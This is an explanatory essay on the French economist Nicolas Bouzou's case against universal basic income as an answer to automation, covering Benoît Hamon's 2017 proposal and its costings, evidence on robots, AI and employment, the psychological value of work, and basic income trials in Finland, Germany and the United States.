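# Nicolas Bouzou's opposition to universal basic income as an answer to automation

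## What did Hamon propose in 2017, and who is Nicolas Bouzou?

Nicolas Bouzou (born 1976) is a French economist and essayist. He is a liberal in the French sense, favouring free markets, lower taxes and a smaller state. He holds that robots and artificial intelligence will change work without ending it, and he rejects a universal basic income based on the expectation that work will run out. Basic income became a national issue in France during the 2017 presidential campaign, when Benoît Hamon, a former education minister, won the Socialist nomination with it as his leading proposal. According to Sabaté, in *Une proposition politiquement soutenable*, that campaign moved basic income from the margins into mainstream French debate, where it has stayed.

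### Basic income, the RSA and the negative income tax

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, without a means test or a duty to work. Allègre (2017), in *Revenus universels*, contrasts it with France's existing minimum income, the RSA (*revenu de solidarité active*). The RSA goes only to people with low resources and is calculated per household, so a couple with no income gets one and a half times the single person's amount, not double. Recipients must also try to find work or integrate socially. In 2017 the RSA came to about 545 euros a month for a single person, and many people who qualified never claimed it because they did not know of it or were deterred by the paperwork or stigma.

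A negative income tax, which the American economist Milton Friedman proposed in 1962, pays people below an income threshold and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. *Le revenu universel* (2017), a briefing by the local discussion group AMD 35, gives an example in which everyone gets a tax credit of 6,000 euros a year and owes tax at a flat 20 per cent. Someone earning 60,000 euros owes 12,000 and pays 6,000 after the credit. Someone earning 20,000 owes 4,000, so they receive 2,000. The break-even point is 30,000 euros.

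If the state instead sent everybody 6,000 euros and taxed all earnings at the same 20 per cent, both people would end up with the same money as before. Allègre makes the same point about the RSA. A universal payment can be financially equivalent to it, provided the tax that funds the payment takes as much of each extra euro as the RSA's withdrawal does. The two systems would still differ in the sum passing through the public accounts and the need to apply, which explains much of the dispute over Hamon's figures.

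### Hamon's reasoning

Hamon called his plan the *revenu universel d'existence*. He predicted that "the digital revolution is going to make work increasingly rare" (AFP, *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future*, 2017) and thought France could lose 3 million jobs by 2025 (Leicester, *As robots take jobs, Europeans mull free money for all*, 2017). If jobs became scarce, he reasoned, people's income had to depend less on having one. He argued that a modest guaranteed sum would ease their fear of the future, give them time for their families and let them start a business without losing benefits. He also wanted shorter working hours, to share out the remaining jobs. Since machines would produce more, he thought a tax on their output could help pay for the plan.

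Hamon's proposed robot tax was never worked out in much detail. Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon* (2017) left it out of its costing because Hamon's programme did not explain how to calculate it. Firms with a growing workforce would have been exempt, including many that the tax was aimed at. Hamon planned to spend the proceeds on retraining and part of the basic income. Opponents replied that companies would move their robots abroad to avoid the tax.

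Hamon also had an argument for the payment that holds whether or not robots take jobs. In November 2016 he told the newspaper *La Tribune* that it would go to all French people from the age of 18, and that because it was automatic it would reduce poverty more surely than a benefit people have to request. Allègre places Hamon among the social democrats who want to repair the welfare state, separately from the writers who want to manage the end of work, and mentions his stress on scarcer work only in a footnote. Hamon's critics still attacked the forecast that work would become scarcer. *Analyse du programme économique de Benoît Hamon* (2017), an attack by the think tank Fondation Concorde, treated scarcer work as the programme's basic premise and called the end of work a myth.

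### From 750 euros for everyone to a payment that shrank with wages

Hamon was already promoting a universal basic income on 4 October 2016, when he compared it to the creation of social security. By 16 January 2017, Leicester described a plan that would start with 600 euros a month for the poor and for people aged 18 to 25, then extend to all adults at 750 euros. On 27 January, two days before the final vote of the Socialist primary, AFP described it as around 750 euros a month for everyone.

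Hamon had already described a narrower version on 5 January, when he told the newspaper *Libération* that the payment could be means-tested and limited to people earning under 2,000 euros. The economist Thomas Piketty pointed this out while defending the idea against the charge that it would bankrupt France (*For a credible and bold basic income*, 2017). So for most of January, voters could find two different versions of the plan.

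On 9 March, on the France 2 programme *L'Émission politique*, Hamon settled on the narrower plan. The payment would start at 600 euros for people with no income, fall as pay rose and stop at 1.9 times the SMIC, the statutory minimum wage. Basic Income News' *Benoît Hamon dilutes basic income proposal* (2017) put that ceiling at 2,165 euros a month after social contributions. He left payment to everyone for a later stage, and a citizens' conference was to decide its funding and rules.

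The exact formula appears in Madec and Timbeau, in *« RUE »*, a costing of March 2017 for the OFCE, an economic research institute at Sciences Po in Paris. For a single adult it was:

monthly payment = 600 − 0.274 × gross monthly income

Madec and Timbeau set 1.9 times the SMIC at 2,800 euros gross, which makes the SMIC itself about 1,474 euros. A full-time worker on that wage would lose 404 of the 600 euros and receive about 196. The real gain would have been smaller, because the plan also replaced the *prime d'activité*, an existing top-up for low earners that Piketty put at 130 euros a month for someone on the SMIC. A worker who already claimed it would have been about 66 euros better off. (Basic Income News gave the withdrawal rate as 28 cents per euro earned, without saying whether that meant gross or net pay. On net pay the same worker would get about 281 euros.)

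Under the OFCE formula, the payment falls to zero at roughly 2,190 euros gross, or 1.5 times the SMIC. People earning between 1.5 and 1.9 times the SMIC would still have gained, but through lower income tax rather than the payment.

Hamon's March plan was a negative income tax. It was means-tested, it left out pensioners, and married couples could still choose joint assessment. Nicole Teke, spokeswoman for the French Movement for Basic Income, which campaigns for the full version, regretted that Hamon had concentrated on the first step and insisted that a basic income "must be universal, individual and unconditional". When his opponents object to paying everybody, whatever they earn, their objection applies to the January plan but largely not to the March one.

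### Why the cost estimates ran from 30 to 480 billion euros

| Billion euros a year | What the figure covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | A fully universal payment, as the OFCE estimated it | AFP |
| 400 | 750 euros a month for all adults | Leicester |
| 300 to 700 | 500 to 1,000 euros a month for everyone, from a 2016 Senate report | Leicester |
| 36 to 42 | The narrowed plan | Institut Montaigne |
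| 51 | The narrowed plan before savings, without young adults on their parents' tax returns | Madec and Timbeau |
| 30 | The same, after savings on other benefits | Madec and Timbeau |
| 49 | The same, after savings, with those young adults included | Madec and Timbeau |

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many people would receive the payment. At 750 euros a month, each recipient would cost 9,000 euros a year, so 480 billion euros would cover about 53 million people, roughly the adult population of France. The larger figures are also gross costs, which include payments to high earners without subtracting the tax that would recover them.

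Piketty called the figures of 300 or 400 billion "strictly meaningless", arguing that Hamon had never said he would pay 600 euros a month to 50 million adults. This was only partly fair, because Hamon had told *La Tribune* that the payment would go to every French person from 18, and people who costed a universal payment were taking him at his word. The day after the March revision, Alternatives économiques' *Le revenu universel socle d'une refondation protection sociale* (2017) observed that people still often presented the plan as 600 euros a month for every citizen.

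For the narrowed plan, Madec and Timbeau began with 11.6 million households receiving an average of 4,400 euros a year, or 51 billion euros in total. They subtracted 15 billion for the RSA and the *prime d'activité*, which would disappear, and about 6 billion more by counting other benefits as income when calculating the payment. That left 30 billion, close to what Hamon had announced. But he had also promised the money to everyone aged 18 to 25, and most people of that age were still on their parents' tax returns. Including them raised the cost to about 49 billion.

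Even that was large compared with the 74 billion euros a year that French income tax brought in. In return, the poverty rate would have fallen from 13.4 to 8.5 per cent, and the poorest tenth of households would have gained an average of 257 euros a month, adjusted for household size. These results come from a static model, in which the payment doesn't change how much anyone works. They therefore cannot show whether a basic income would discourage work, which worried many of Hamon's opponents.

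### Valls's reply, and the vote

Manuel Valls, a former prime minister, faced Hamon in the last debate of the primary on 25 January 2017. He said he was "for a society of work" and called the universal income a message of "discouragement, of abdication". He argued that while some jobs would go, others would emerge. Elsewhere he spoke of the dignity that work brings, an objection that would stand even if Hamon's forecast came true.

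Denis Maillard recalls in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that Valls had briefly taken up the idea of a universal income before he came to prefer a "decent income", which would merge the existing minimum benefits. ONPES's *Revenu universel, revenu minimum garanti* (2017), a paper from the official observatory on poverty, also treated a universal income and a merged, guaranteed minimum as separate proposals. Hamon had defenders within the party too. Ségolène Royal, its presidential candidate in 2007, said in an interview reported by Basic Income News that the idea did not challenge a society based on work and would not discourage people from working.

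Hamon won the primary on 29 January. His proposal was less popular with the wider public. In a Harris poll of 1,000 French workers published that week, 38 per cent favoured it. The poll came before the March revision, so it is little guide to support for the smaller plan. In the first round of the presidential election, on 23 April, Hamon came fifth with 6.4 per cent of the vote. Emmanuel Macron won the presidency on 7 May. Hamon's defeat is weak evidence about basic income, since voters were choosing among candidates and Macron had drawn away part of the Socialist electorate.

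### Nicolas Bouzou

Bouzou studied at Paris Dauphine University and Sciences Po, and in 2006 founded Asterès, a consultancy that produces economic studies for companies and public bodies. He is better known for his media work, which includes a weekly column for *L'Express*, contributions to *Le Figaro* and *Les Échos*, and frequent television appearances as a guest economist. On a site about the dispute over taxing robots, students at the engineering school Mines Paris describe him as a regular media commentator on the fear that technology destroys jobs.

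Bouzou would have opposed Hamon's plan regardless of automation, because he wants lower public spending, fewer civil servants and lower taxes on businesses and the wealthy. In September 2017 he backed Macron's reform of the labour code, which he thought could reduce mass unemployment if it came with a large training effort.

In July 2022 *The Guardian* reported from leaked company documents that Uber had paid Bouzou 10,000 euros for a 2016 study supporting its expansion in France. ProMarket's *Relationships with academics is at the center of the Uber Files revelations* (2022) recounts how the company offered leading academics six-figure sums and exclusive access to its data in return for favourable research. Bouzou's fee has no obvious bearing on his argument about robots, but he also defends work through platforms such as Uber in his case for the future of work, and his claims on that subject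 need support from researchers whom Uber did not pay.

Bouzou published two books on these themes around the time of the election. *L'innovation sauvera le monde* ("Innovation will save the world") came out in 2016, and *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* ("Work is the future of man") followed on 6 September 2017, four months after Macron's victory. According to Jutzet's (2018) review, *A full employment society is essential*, the second book concludes that the end of work is neither desirable nor conceivable. No dated remark by Bouzou about Hamon's plan has been found from January to April 2017, so the book is the main source for his position. Valls, not Bouzou, made the remarks about abdication and the society of work.

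The liberal writer Gaspard Koenig shares Bouzou's view of robots but, unlike him, supports a basic income. Koenig wrote the foreword to Artus's *Schumpeter et les robots*, a study of automation in France that the think tank GenerationLibre published in December 2017. In the foreword, he names Bouzou among the thinkers who explain why robots will reshape employment without making human activity redundant. By then, Koenig had spent more than three years campaigning for his own basic income proposal, the "Liber", which takes the form of a negative income tax.

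## Will automation leave too little work to go round?

In *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme*, Bouzou argues that automation will leave enough work to go round. He draws on the history of earlier panics, employment statistics and the tasks that people do better than machines. The most detailed summary of the book is by Jutzet, a Swiss liberal who agrees with it and often argues in his own voice. Some of the summary's harsher lines are therefore his rather than Bouzou's, such as the claim that talk of the end of work often masks "a petty lack of courage" about reform.

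### The historical case

Bouzou dates the first struggle against technical progress to the reign of Tiberius, Roman emperor from 14 to 37 AD. A craftsman threw a glass to the ground to show the emperor that it would not break. After learning that nobody else knew how to make it, Tiberius suppressed the invention for fear that gold, silver and bronze would lose their value. Later examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the *canuts*, the silk workers of Lyon who rose up in the 1830s. Jutzet adds the taxi drivers who protested against Uber. On this reading, workers in each threatened trade mistook their own interest for justice, and work as a whole continued.

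Some of the stories support that conclusion better than others. Tiberius was protecting the value of metals, and nobody in the tale fears for a job. The Lyon rising of 1831 was mainly about the rates that merchants paid for finished silk. The Luddites did fear for their livelihoods, and many were right about their own trade, even though Britain did not run out of work. Total employment recovered from earlier waves of machinery, but Bouzou needs to identify a mechanism to show that it will recover again.

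The argument draws on Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which growth comes from new products and firms displacing old ones. A machine that makes cloth more cheaply lets the mill cut its prices or raise its profits. Customers or owners then have more money to spend on other things, and the firms that sell those things hire staff. This is why Jutzet thinks that slowing job destruction also slows job creation. The title of an earlier Bouzou book makes a related point, that you can hear the tree falling but not the forest growing. A factory closure makes the news, while new jobs appear a few at a time in scattered places. Creative destruction doesn't guarantee that the new jobs will arrive quickly, pay as well as the old ones or suit the people who lost them. Jutzet accepts that some sectors may go through temporary technological unemployment.

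Jutzet cites International Labour Office figures showing that global unemployment fell from 6.4 per cent in 2000 to 5.8 per cent in 2016, while the working population grew from 2.8 to 3.4 billion. That implies about 580 million more people in work, though the number of unemployed people also rose, from roughly 179 to 197 million. The world was not running out of jobs by 2016. The figures are weaker evidence about automation, because most of those workers live in countries with few robots, and people who lose a job where there is no unemployment benefit usually have to take whatever work they can find.

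Later evidence from France gives Bouzou some better support. French unemployment in 2023 was at its lowest since 1982, according to Verdugo's *L'IA et l'emploi* (2025), despite Hamon's forecast of heavy job losses. Verdugo expects falling birth rates to leave employers short of workers in the coming decades, nearly the opposite of what Hamon feared.

### Do countries with more robots have more jobs?

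Bouzou also pointed out that some of the most robotised countries, including Denmark, Germany and South Korea, were the closest to full employment. All three did have many robots. In 2016 South Korea had 631 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, against a world average of 74, according to the World Economic Forum's *South Korea has the highest density of robot workers in the world*. In a later ranking by the trade magazine Le Moci, Germany came fourth with 346 and Denmark sixth with 243.

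Jutzet describes robot density as robots per 10,000 inhabitants, but the figures count robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Even South Korea's figure of 631 amounts to one robot for every 16 factory workers. The measure leaves out jobs outside factories, where most people in rich countries work, and it leaves out software, which matters more for office jobs.

The pattern has exceptions. Sweden ranked just above Denmark in Le Moci's list but had higher unemployment throughout the late 2010s. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, Western Europe had 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024 and North America had 204. Unemployment was nevertheless lower in North America.

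Even a perfect correlation between robot use and low unemployment would not show that robots create jobs. Firms have most reason to buy robots where workers are scarce and expensive, so low unemployment may lead firms to buy them. A third factor could also produce both. For example, a country with successful car and electronics exporters will tend to have many robots and many jobs. Bouzou's comparison does, however, refute the claim that heavy use of robots must lead to mass unemployment.

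Comparing areas within one country is a better test, because they share the same laws and national economy. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did this for the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, so an area full of car plants counted as highly exposed, and then compared changes in employment. In *Robots*, Saint-Paul gives their 2017 result as 6.2 jobs lost in the surrounding area for each robot installed. This is a large effect, but it leaves out jobs gained elsewhere. Cheaper cars leave buyers all over the country with more to spend, and the jobs this supports may be far from the car plant.

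Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar approach for Germany, one of Bouzou's three examples. They found that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, roughly 275,000 in all, but that new jobs in services offset these losses. This is much stronger support for Bouzou than the comparison between countries. However, young people bore much of the adjustment, because factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people.

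Early evidence also links AI to employment gains. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, studied French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020. They compared the change in employment at those firms with the change at other firms, a method called difference-in-differences. Employment and sales rose after adoption, and employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI. But a growing firm may be taking customers from its rivals, so gains at adopting firms do not necessarily mean more jobs overall. The data also end two years before ChatGPT appeared.

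### Is AI different from earlier machines?

So far, displaced workers have been able to find jobs in other sectors. When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories, and when robots took over factory work, as in Germany, services grew. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can do service work too, and firms can try it on a new task almost as soon as the task exists. The more of this work it can do, the less we can infer from earlier recoveries in employment.

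The other worry is speed. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. In the organisers' announcement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek, then on leave at the AI company Anthropic, says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years". Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the signatories are concerned AI could put many people out of work.

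The signatories ask for research, and for policies and institutions that would make AI complement people's abilities. Bouzou could agree with much of that, since it assumes that people will go on working. They differ from him in how much they trust the economy to adjust without help. Economists also disagree about the effect on the number of jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* had surveyed 16 leading economists a month earlier. Eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain.

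#### Young workers in France

The most detailed French evidence is a study of more than 1,500 occupations, published in October 2026 by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers used a language model to estimate how far AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact involved. Translators, interpreters and journalists were among the most exposed.

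Between November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. This 20.8-point gap narrows with age, to as little as 3.8 points, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The fall in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year.

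The number of young people whose permanent contracts ended also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. Firms were hiring fewer people partly because fewer were leaving. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* also reports in its summary that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. These figures give a young translator looking for a first permanent job good reason to worry, but they do not yet show that France has less work to offer.

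#### The same pattern in the United States, and the dispute over its cause

American evidence is similar. According to *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, a French trade report, a Stanford study found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 19 per cent relative to less exposed ones, mostly without mass layoffs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now has data to mid-2026, uses nationally representative figures and updates its measure of exposure as the technology improves. It found that employment of under-30s in exposed occupations starts to fall behind once generative AI reaches workplaces, and that the gap is widest in the periods that end in 2026. It found no sign that these occupations were shedding young workers before then.

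It is harder to establish whether AI caused the decline. The main doubt, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), is that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to the wider economy, so an ordinary hiring slowdown could hit them hardest. The paper cites work by Chandar, who found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the main US household survey. The starting date also matters. During the pandemic, young people in less exposed occupations lost far more jobs than those in exposed ones, so if a study starts then, the later recovery in less exposed occupations makes the exposed ones look as if they are declining.

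The effect on the workforce as a whole is smaller, or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, one Danish and one American, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. But on one online marketplace, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent.

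*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, published by the French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor) in June 2026, says that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It reports the first redundancies in finance and IT, but adds that some firms blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. Like Bouzou, it notes that in past technological revolutions new jobs made up for those lost.

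Forecasts are more pessimistic than the data so far. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026), the figure of 5 million French jobs raised at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 concerns tasks that AI could automate. It is not a prediction that 5 million people will lose their jobs.

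The evidence so far fits Bouzou's claim that work will change without disappearing, though it covers only a few years and the young seem to be bearing most of the harm. It is unclear whether he still holds this view in the same form. There is no known statement by him on AI and jobs from 2023 or later, and his 2017 book predates the systems that these studies examine.

### What can people still do better?

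The book's account of human strengths has held up less well than its forecast. In Jutzet's summary, people should concentrate on work that needs strong social interaction or artistic creativity, since machines could beat them at extremely complex games but would have difficulty inventing a joke. People also remain better at physical coordination. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier to automate than walking across a cluttered room or folding a shirt. Health care and other caring jobs would grow.

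Machines now write jokes easily. In a 2024 experiment by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz, an early version of ChatGPT and members of the public wrote jokes from the same prompts, and on average readers found ChatGPT's funnier. Matching professional comedians would be harder, but the book's claim was about whether a machine could write a joke at all.

Artistic work no longer looks safe from automation either. Channelwise's *How AI is redrawing the map of work* describes a study by the OEM, a French observatory of threatened and emerging jobs, which broke 923 occupations down into tasks and estimated what share of those tasks AI could take over. The share was over a quarter in creative professions and under 10 per cent in manual work, with care and education in between. These results support Moravec's paradox. They are estimates of what AI could do, however, and a firm may still want a person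 for the job.

Bouzou could make a stronger argument from comparative advantage, which holds even if machines are better than people at every task. Economists say that a worker has a *comparative* advantage in a task when doing it means giving up less of something else than it would for another worker. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The system is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. As long as there are not enough AI systems to do everything, more gets done if people do some of the teaching.

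This argument doesn't rule out a fall in wages. If the system costs 20 euros an hour and can teach ten lessons in that time, each lesson costs 2 euros. A person who teaches one lesson an hour cannot charge more than that for the same lesson, so they would have a job but be unable to live on it. Some people will pay extra for a human teacher or nurse, which would keep certain wages up, but we can only guess how many. Bouzou is probably right that there will be work for a long time yet, but whether it will pay enough may matter more in deciding whether a basic income is necessary.

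### Basic income without the end of work

If work did run out, a basic income or shared ownership of the machines could replace wages. Showing that work will not run out refutes Hamon's argument for a basic income based on scarcer jobs. It does not affect arguments that don't depend on that forecast, including Hamon's point about people who do not claim the RSA.

Some supporters even want a basic income for the sake of work. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017), editors of the left-wing journal *Multitudes*, call for an unconditional payment high enough to live on, because they think it would give work a new meaning and let people contribute to society in ways that employers do not pay for. They would reject the small payment that liberals tend to propose.

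The liberal scheme that troubles Bouzou's position most is the LIBER, which the engineer and economist Marc de Basquiat designed with Gaspard Koenig in 2014. Every adult would receive 450 euros a month and every child 225, in place of the RSA and a range of other benefits. A flat tax of 23 per cent on all income, from the first euro, would pay for it. For a single adult:

net monthly gain = 450 − 0.23 × monthly income

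Someone with no income would receive the full 450 euros, someone earning 1,000 would be 220 euros better off, and someone earning 3,000 would pay a net 240. The break-even income is about 1,957 euros. Because each person has their own account with the state, a couple with no income would get twice as much as a single person with none, and officials would have no reason to ask who lives together.

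Koenig argues for the LIBER on grounds of freedom. He wants everyone to be able to meet their basic needs and then make their own choices, without the state supervising how they live. His argument does not rely on the end of work. In his foreword to the study by Artus, he calls the end of work a myth as old as technological upheaval and says it is up to us to invent new tools of public policy.

Bouzou therefore cannot rebut the LIBER by repeating that robots will not end work, because Koenig already agrees. He would have to argue that the payment is too expensive, that it would discourage people from working, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. His forecast strengthens the second argument, because in an economy that still needs workers, anyone who stops working because of the payment leaves a job undone, which would matter much less if machines could do it. But it weakens the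 first, because most of the income that the LIBER taxes is pay from work, so the scheme is easier to fund if he is right about jobs.

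## Does work give people something that an income cannot?

Bouzou also objects to basic income because he thinks work gives people meaning and a place in society, and that money can replace neither. This objection would stand even if the payment cost very little. *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* closes with a wish for a world in which workers, "whether salaried or not", find Sundays too long and do not want to retire, because "work keeps death at bay". Jutzet quotes this passage with approval, but the review's attack on an unconditional income is Jutzet's own.

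Bouzou describes work as he would like it to be, and many French people want less of it. *The Peculiar Relationship of the French with Work*, Davoine and Méda's comparison of international surveys, found that the French attach more importance to work than most Europeans do, yet want it to take up less of their lives. When the government raised the pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023, more than a million people marched against it on several days. Bouzou accepts that many jobs are bad and proposes better management as the remedy. A year after the book, he and the philosopher Julia de Funès published *La Comédie (in)humaine*, which blames pointless meetings, procedures and office "happiness" schemes for driving good employees away.

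### What the objection has to establish

To turn the value of work into a case against basic income, an opponent needs three claims:

1. Work has value beyond the pay.
2. Paid employment is the main source of that value.
3. A basic income would make people give up paid employment.

The objection that work gives people something an income cannot applies to a warehouse worker on a basic income only if her job gave her something she cannot find elsewhere and the payment led her to leave it. If the job gave her only wages, the payment could replace them. If she left to look after her father and found as much purpose in that, she would be no worse off. If she kept the job, she would lose nothing. Even when the objection does apply, a liberal such as Bouzou should explain why she would leave a job that was so good for her.

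### What a job provides besides wages

The Austrian social psychologist Marie Jahoda offered an explanation. In the early 1930s she, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile mill had closed, leaving about three-quarters of families with nobody in work. Although the villagers had far more free time, they did less with it. Loans from the local library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The men walked slowly, stopped often and could hardly say how they had spent the day.

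Jahoda turned these observations into a theory, which she set out in *Employment and Unemployment* (1982). People take jobs to earn a living, but a job also brings them five things that they may not have been looking for:

- a structure for the day
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a share in a common purpose
- status and identity
- a requirement to be active

Clubs, churches and families offer some of these. Jahoda thought that no modern institution except employment combined all five with a reason to turn up as compelling as the need to earn a living. Someone could therefore leave a job that was good for them, because they would notice what the routine had given them only after it had gone. Jahoda's point is also a better argument against an unconditional payment than anything in Bouzou's closing passage, because such a payment weakens the need to turn up.

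The villagers of Marienthal lost their wages along with their jobs, and their benefits were small and temporary, so the effects of losing work cannot be separated from those of losing income. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra separated the two in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to three groups. For about two months, one group did paid survey work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third received only a small fee for answering questions. Psychological well-being improved much more among the workers than among those who received only the cash. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

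The experiment is strong evidence that work has value beyond the pay, because both groups received the same money. The effect may well be smaller in France, where people without a job have more to do than refugees in a camp. The experiment also compared employment with having little to do, rather than with caring for someone or volunteering. If most of the workers would have kept working without pay, much of the benefit probably came from the activity rather than the wage.

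### Does it have to be a paid job?

The party that Hamon founded after his defeat argues that people wrongly reduce work to paid employment. Génération·s' *Repenser le travail pour mieux vivre* (2024) gives the example of sweeping a floor, which counts as leisure at home, volunteering in a charity, training in a school, a public cost in a government office and wealth creation in a private firm. People regard the same task differently in each setting, and their view of it could in principle change.

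Research on retirement supports part of this. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German household survey to follow unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their satisfaction with life rose markedly when they retired, although they had no job before or after. This is probably because society disapproves of unemployment but respects retirement. People can therefore be respected without a job, but a monthly payment won't bring them that respect if their neighbours still think they should be working.

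Jean-Baptiste de Foucauld, a former head of France's national planning commission, makes a similar point about the RSA in *Pour ou contre le revenu de base inconditionnel ?*, a debate introduced by Kaisergruber in which he argues against basic income. About half of the 1.8 million recipients had not signed the contract that sets out their duties, and officials rarely struck them off, so in practice they already had a small income with few obligations. De Foucauld, who has spent years helping unemployed people, very much doubts that they were happy with it, or that excusing them from looking for work would lift the stigma. His view rests on experience rather than a survey, and most of the people he has in mind wanted a job and could not find one, so someone who chose to leave work might feel differently.

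Care and voluntary work also give people standing, though unevenly. The treasurer of a village football club has colleagues, a purpose and a recognised role, but perhaps for only three hours a week. A parent at home with a baby has more than enough to do but may go days without talking to another adult. Both lack something on Jahoda's list, as do many people with jobs.

Paid employment also brings rights that unpaid work usually does not. Méda, in an essay also called *L'avenir du travail*, describes how work in Europe meant toil and sacrifice in the eighteenth century and creative freedom in the early nineteenth. By the end of the nineteenth century, attention had moved to the relationship between wage earner and employer. French pensions and health insurance later developed around that relationship. This is why some on the left share Bouzou's attachment to employment. The sociologist Robert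 Castel, whom La Vie des idées (2016) cites in a discussion of basic income, thought an exodus from the society of work "politically dangerous" because work was where people had fought for and won social rights.

#### Good jobs and bad ones

Dominique Méda, a sociologist who has studied work for more than twenty years, agrees that work matters to people but asks what kind of work they can get. During the 2017 campaign, she praised Hamon for asking whether France could have "jobs and good jobs with less growth", though she was not answering Bouzou. Full employment does not guarantee meaningful work. Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du travail* (2015) recalls that in 1963, when little more than 200,000 French people were unemployed, the sociologist Georges Friedmann already thought that work was heading for ruin. He blamed the division of labour, which had left people with tasks too narrow to mean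 anything.

Bad jobs can harm people's mental health. The statistician Thomas Coutrot says work is meaningful when it lets people be useful, respect their own values and develop. When people lose that meaning, depressive symptoms become twice as common, according to Missions Publiques' *Seeking a job with a higher purpose is also a democratic aspiration*. But depression may also make work feel less meaningful. Peter Butterworth and colleagues had better evidence, from an Australian survey that followed some 7,000 people over several years. Unemployed people who moved into the worst jobs suffered a greater decline in mental health than those who stayed unemployed.

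The Connexion reports on a questionnaire by the CFDT, a French trade union, that drew 200,000 replies. Three-quarters of respondents counted current or former colleagues among their close friends, and two-thirds said they were treated as people and not as machines. But only 38 per cent said they would be unhappy without work. Respondents chose to fill in a union's questionnaire, so they may not be typical. Their answers suggest that work gives many people friends and respect, but that fewer would be unhappy without it.

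Someone can value work and still support a form of basic income, as Méda does. She and Piketty were the best-known of the ten researchers who signed the appeal for a "credible and bold" universal income in *Le Monde*, as Kyrou and Moulier Boutang note. The signatories defended a scheme that would top up low pay and also support people with no pay.

### What people did when they received the money

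Three trials tested whether an unconditional payment makes people work less. Kela, the Finnish social insurance agency, ran one. The German association Mein Grundeinkommen organised another with the research institute DIW Berlin. OpenResearch, an American non-profit funded in part by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ran the third.

| | Finland | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois |
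| Comparison group | About 173,000 other unemployed people | 1,580 people | 2,000 people, who received $50 a month |
| Monthly payment | 560 euros, replacing basic unemployment benefit | 1,200 euros on top of other income | $1,000 on top of other income |
| Duration | Two years, 2017 to 2018 | Three years, 2021 to 2024 | Three years, 2020 to 2023 |

In Finland the payment made little difference to work. Recipients could ignore the job centre and keep the full 560 euros if they found a job, yet in the first year they worked about as much as the comparison group. Between November 2017 and October 2018 they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. The government tightened the rules for unemployment benefit in January 2018, which affected more of the comparison group, so the payment may not explain the difference. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10,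 against 6.8 in the comparison group, and reported less mental strain. But only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey, and those who did may not have been typical.

The Finnish results are good evidence against the idea that unemployed people look for work only because the state makes them. But the results cannot show whether people with jobs would quit, and the argument about the value of employment depends on that.

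The German pilot did include people with jobs. DIW Berlin reported in April 2025 that recipients kept working about 40 hours a week on average, as did the comparison group. Recipients were more likely to change jobs or take up further study, and they reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction. But there were only 122 recipients, so the researchers could easily have missed a small fall in working hours.

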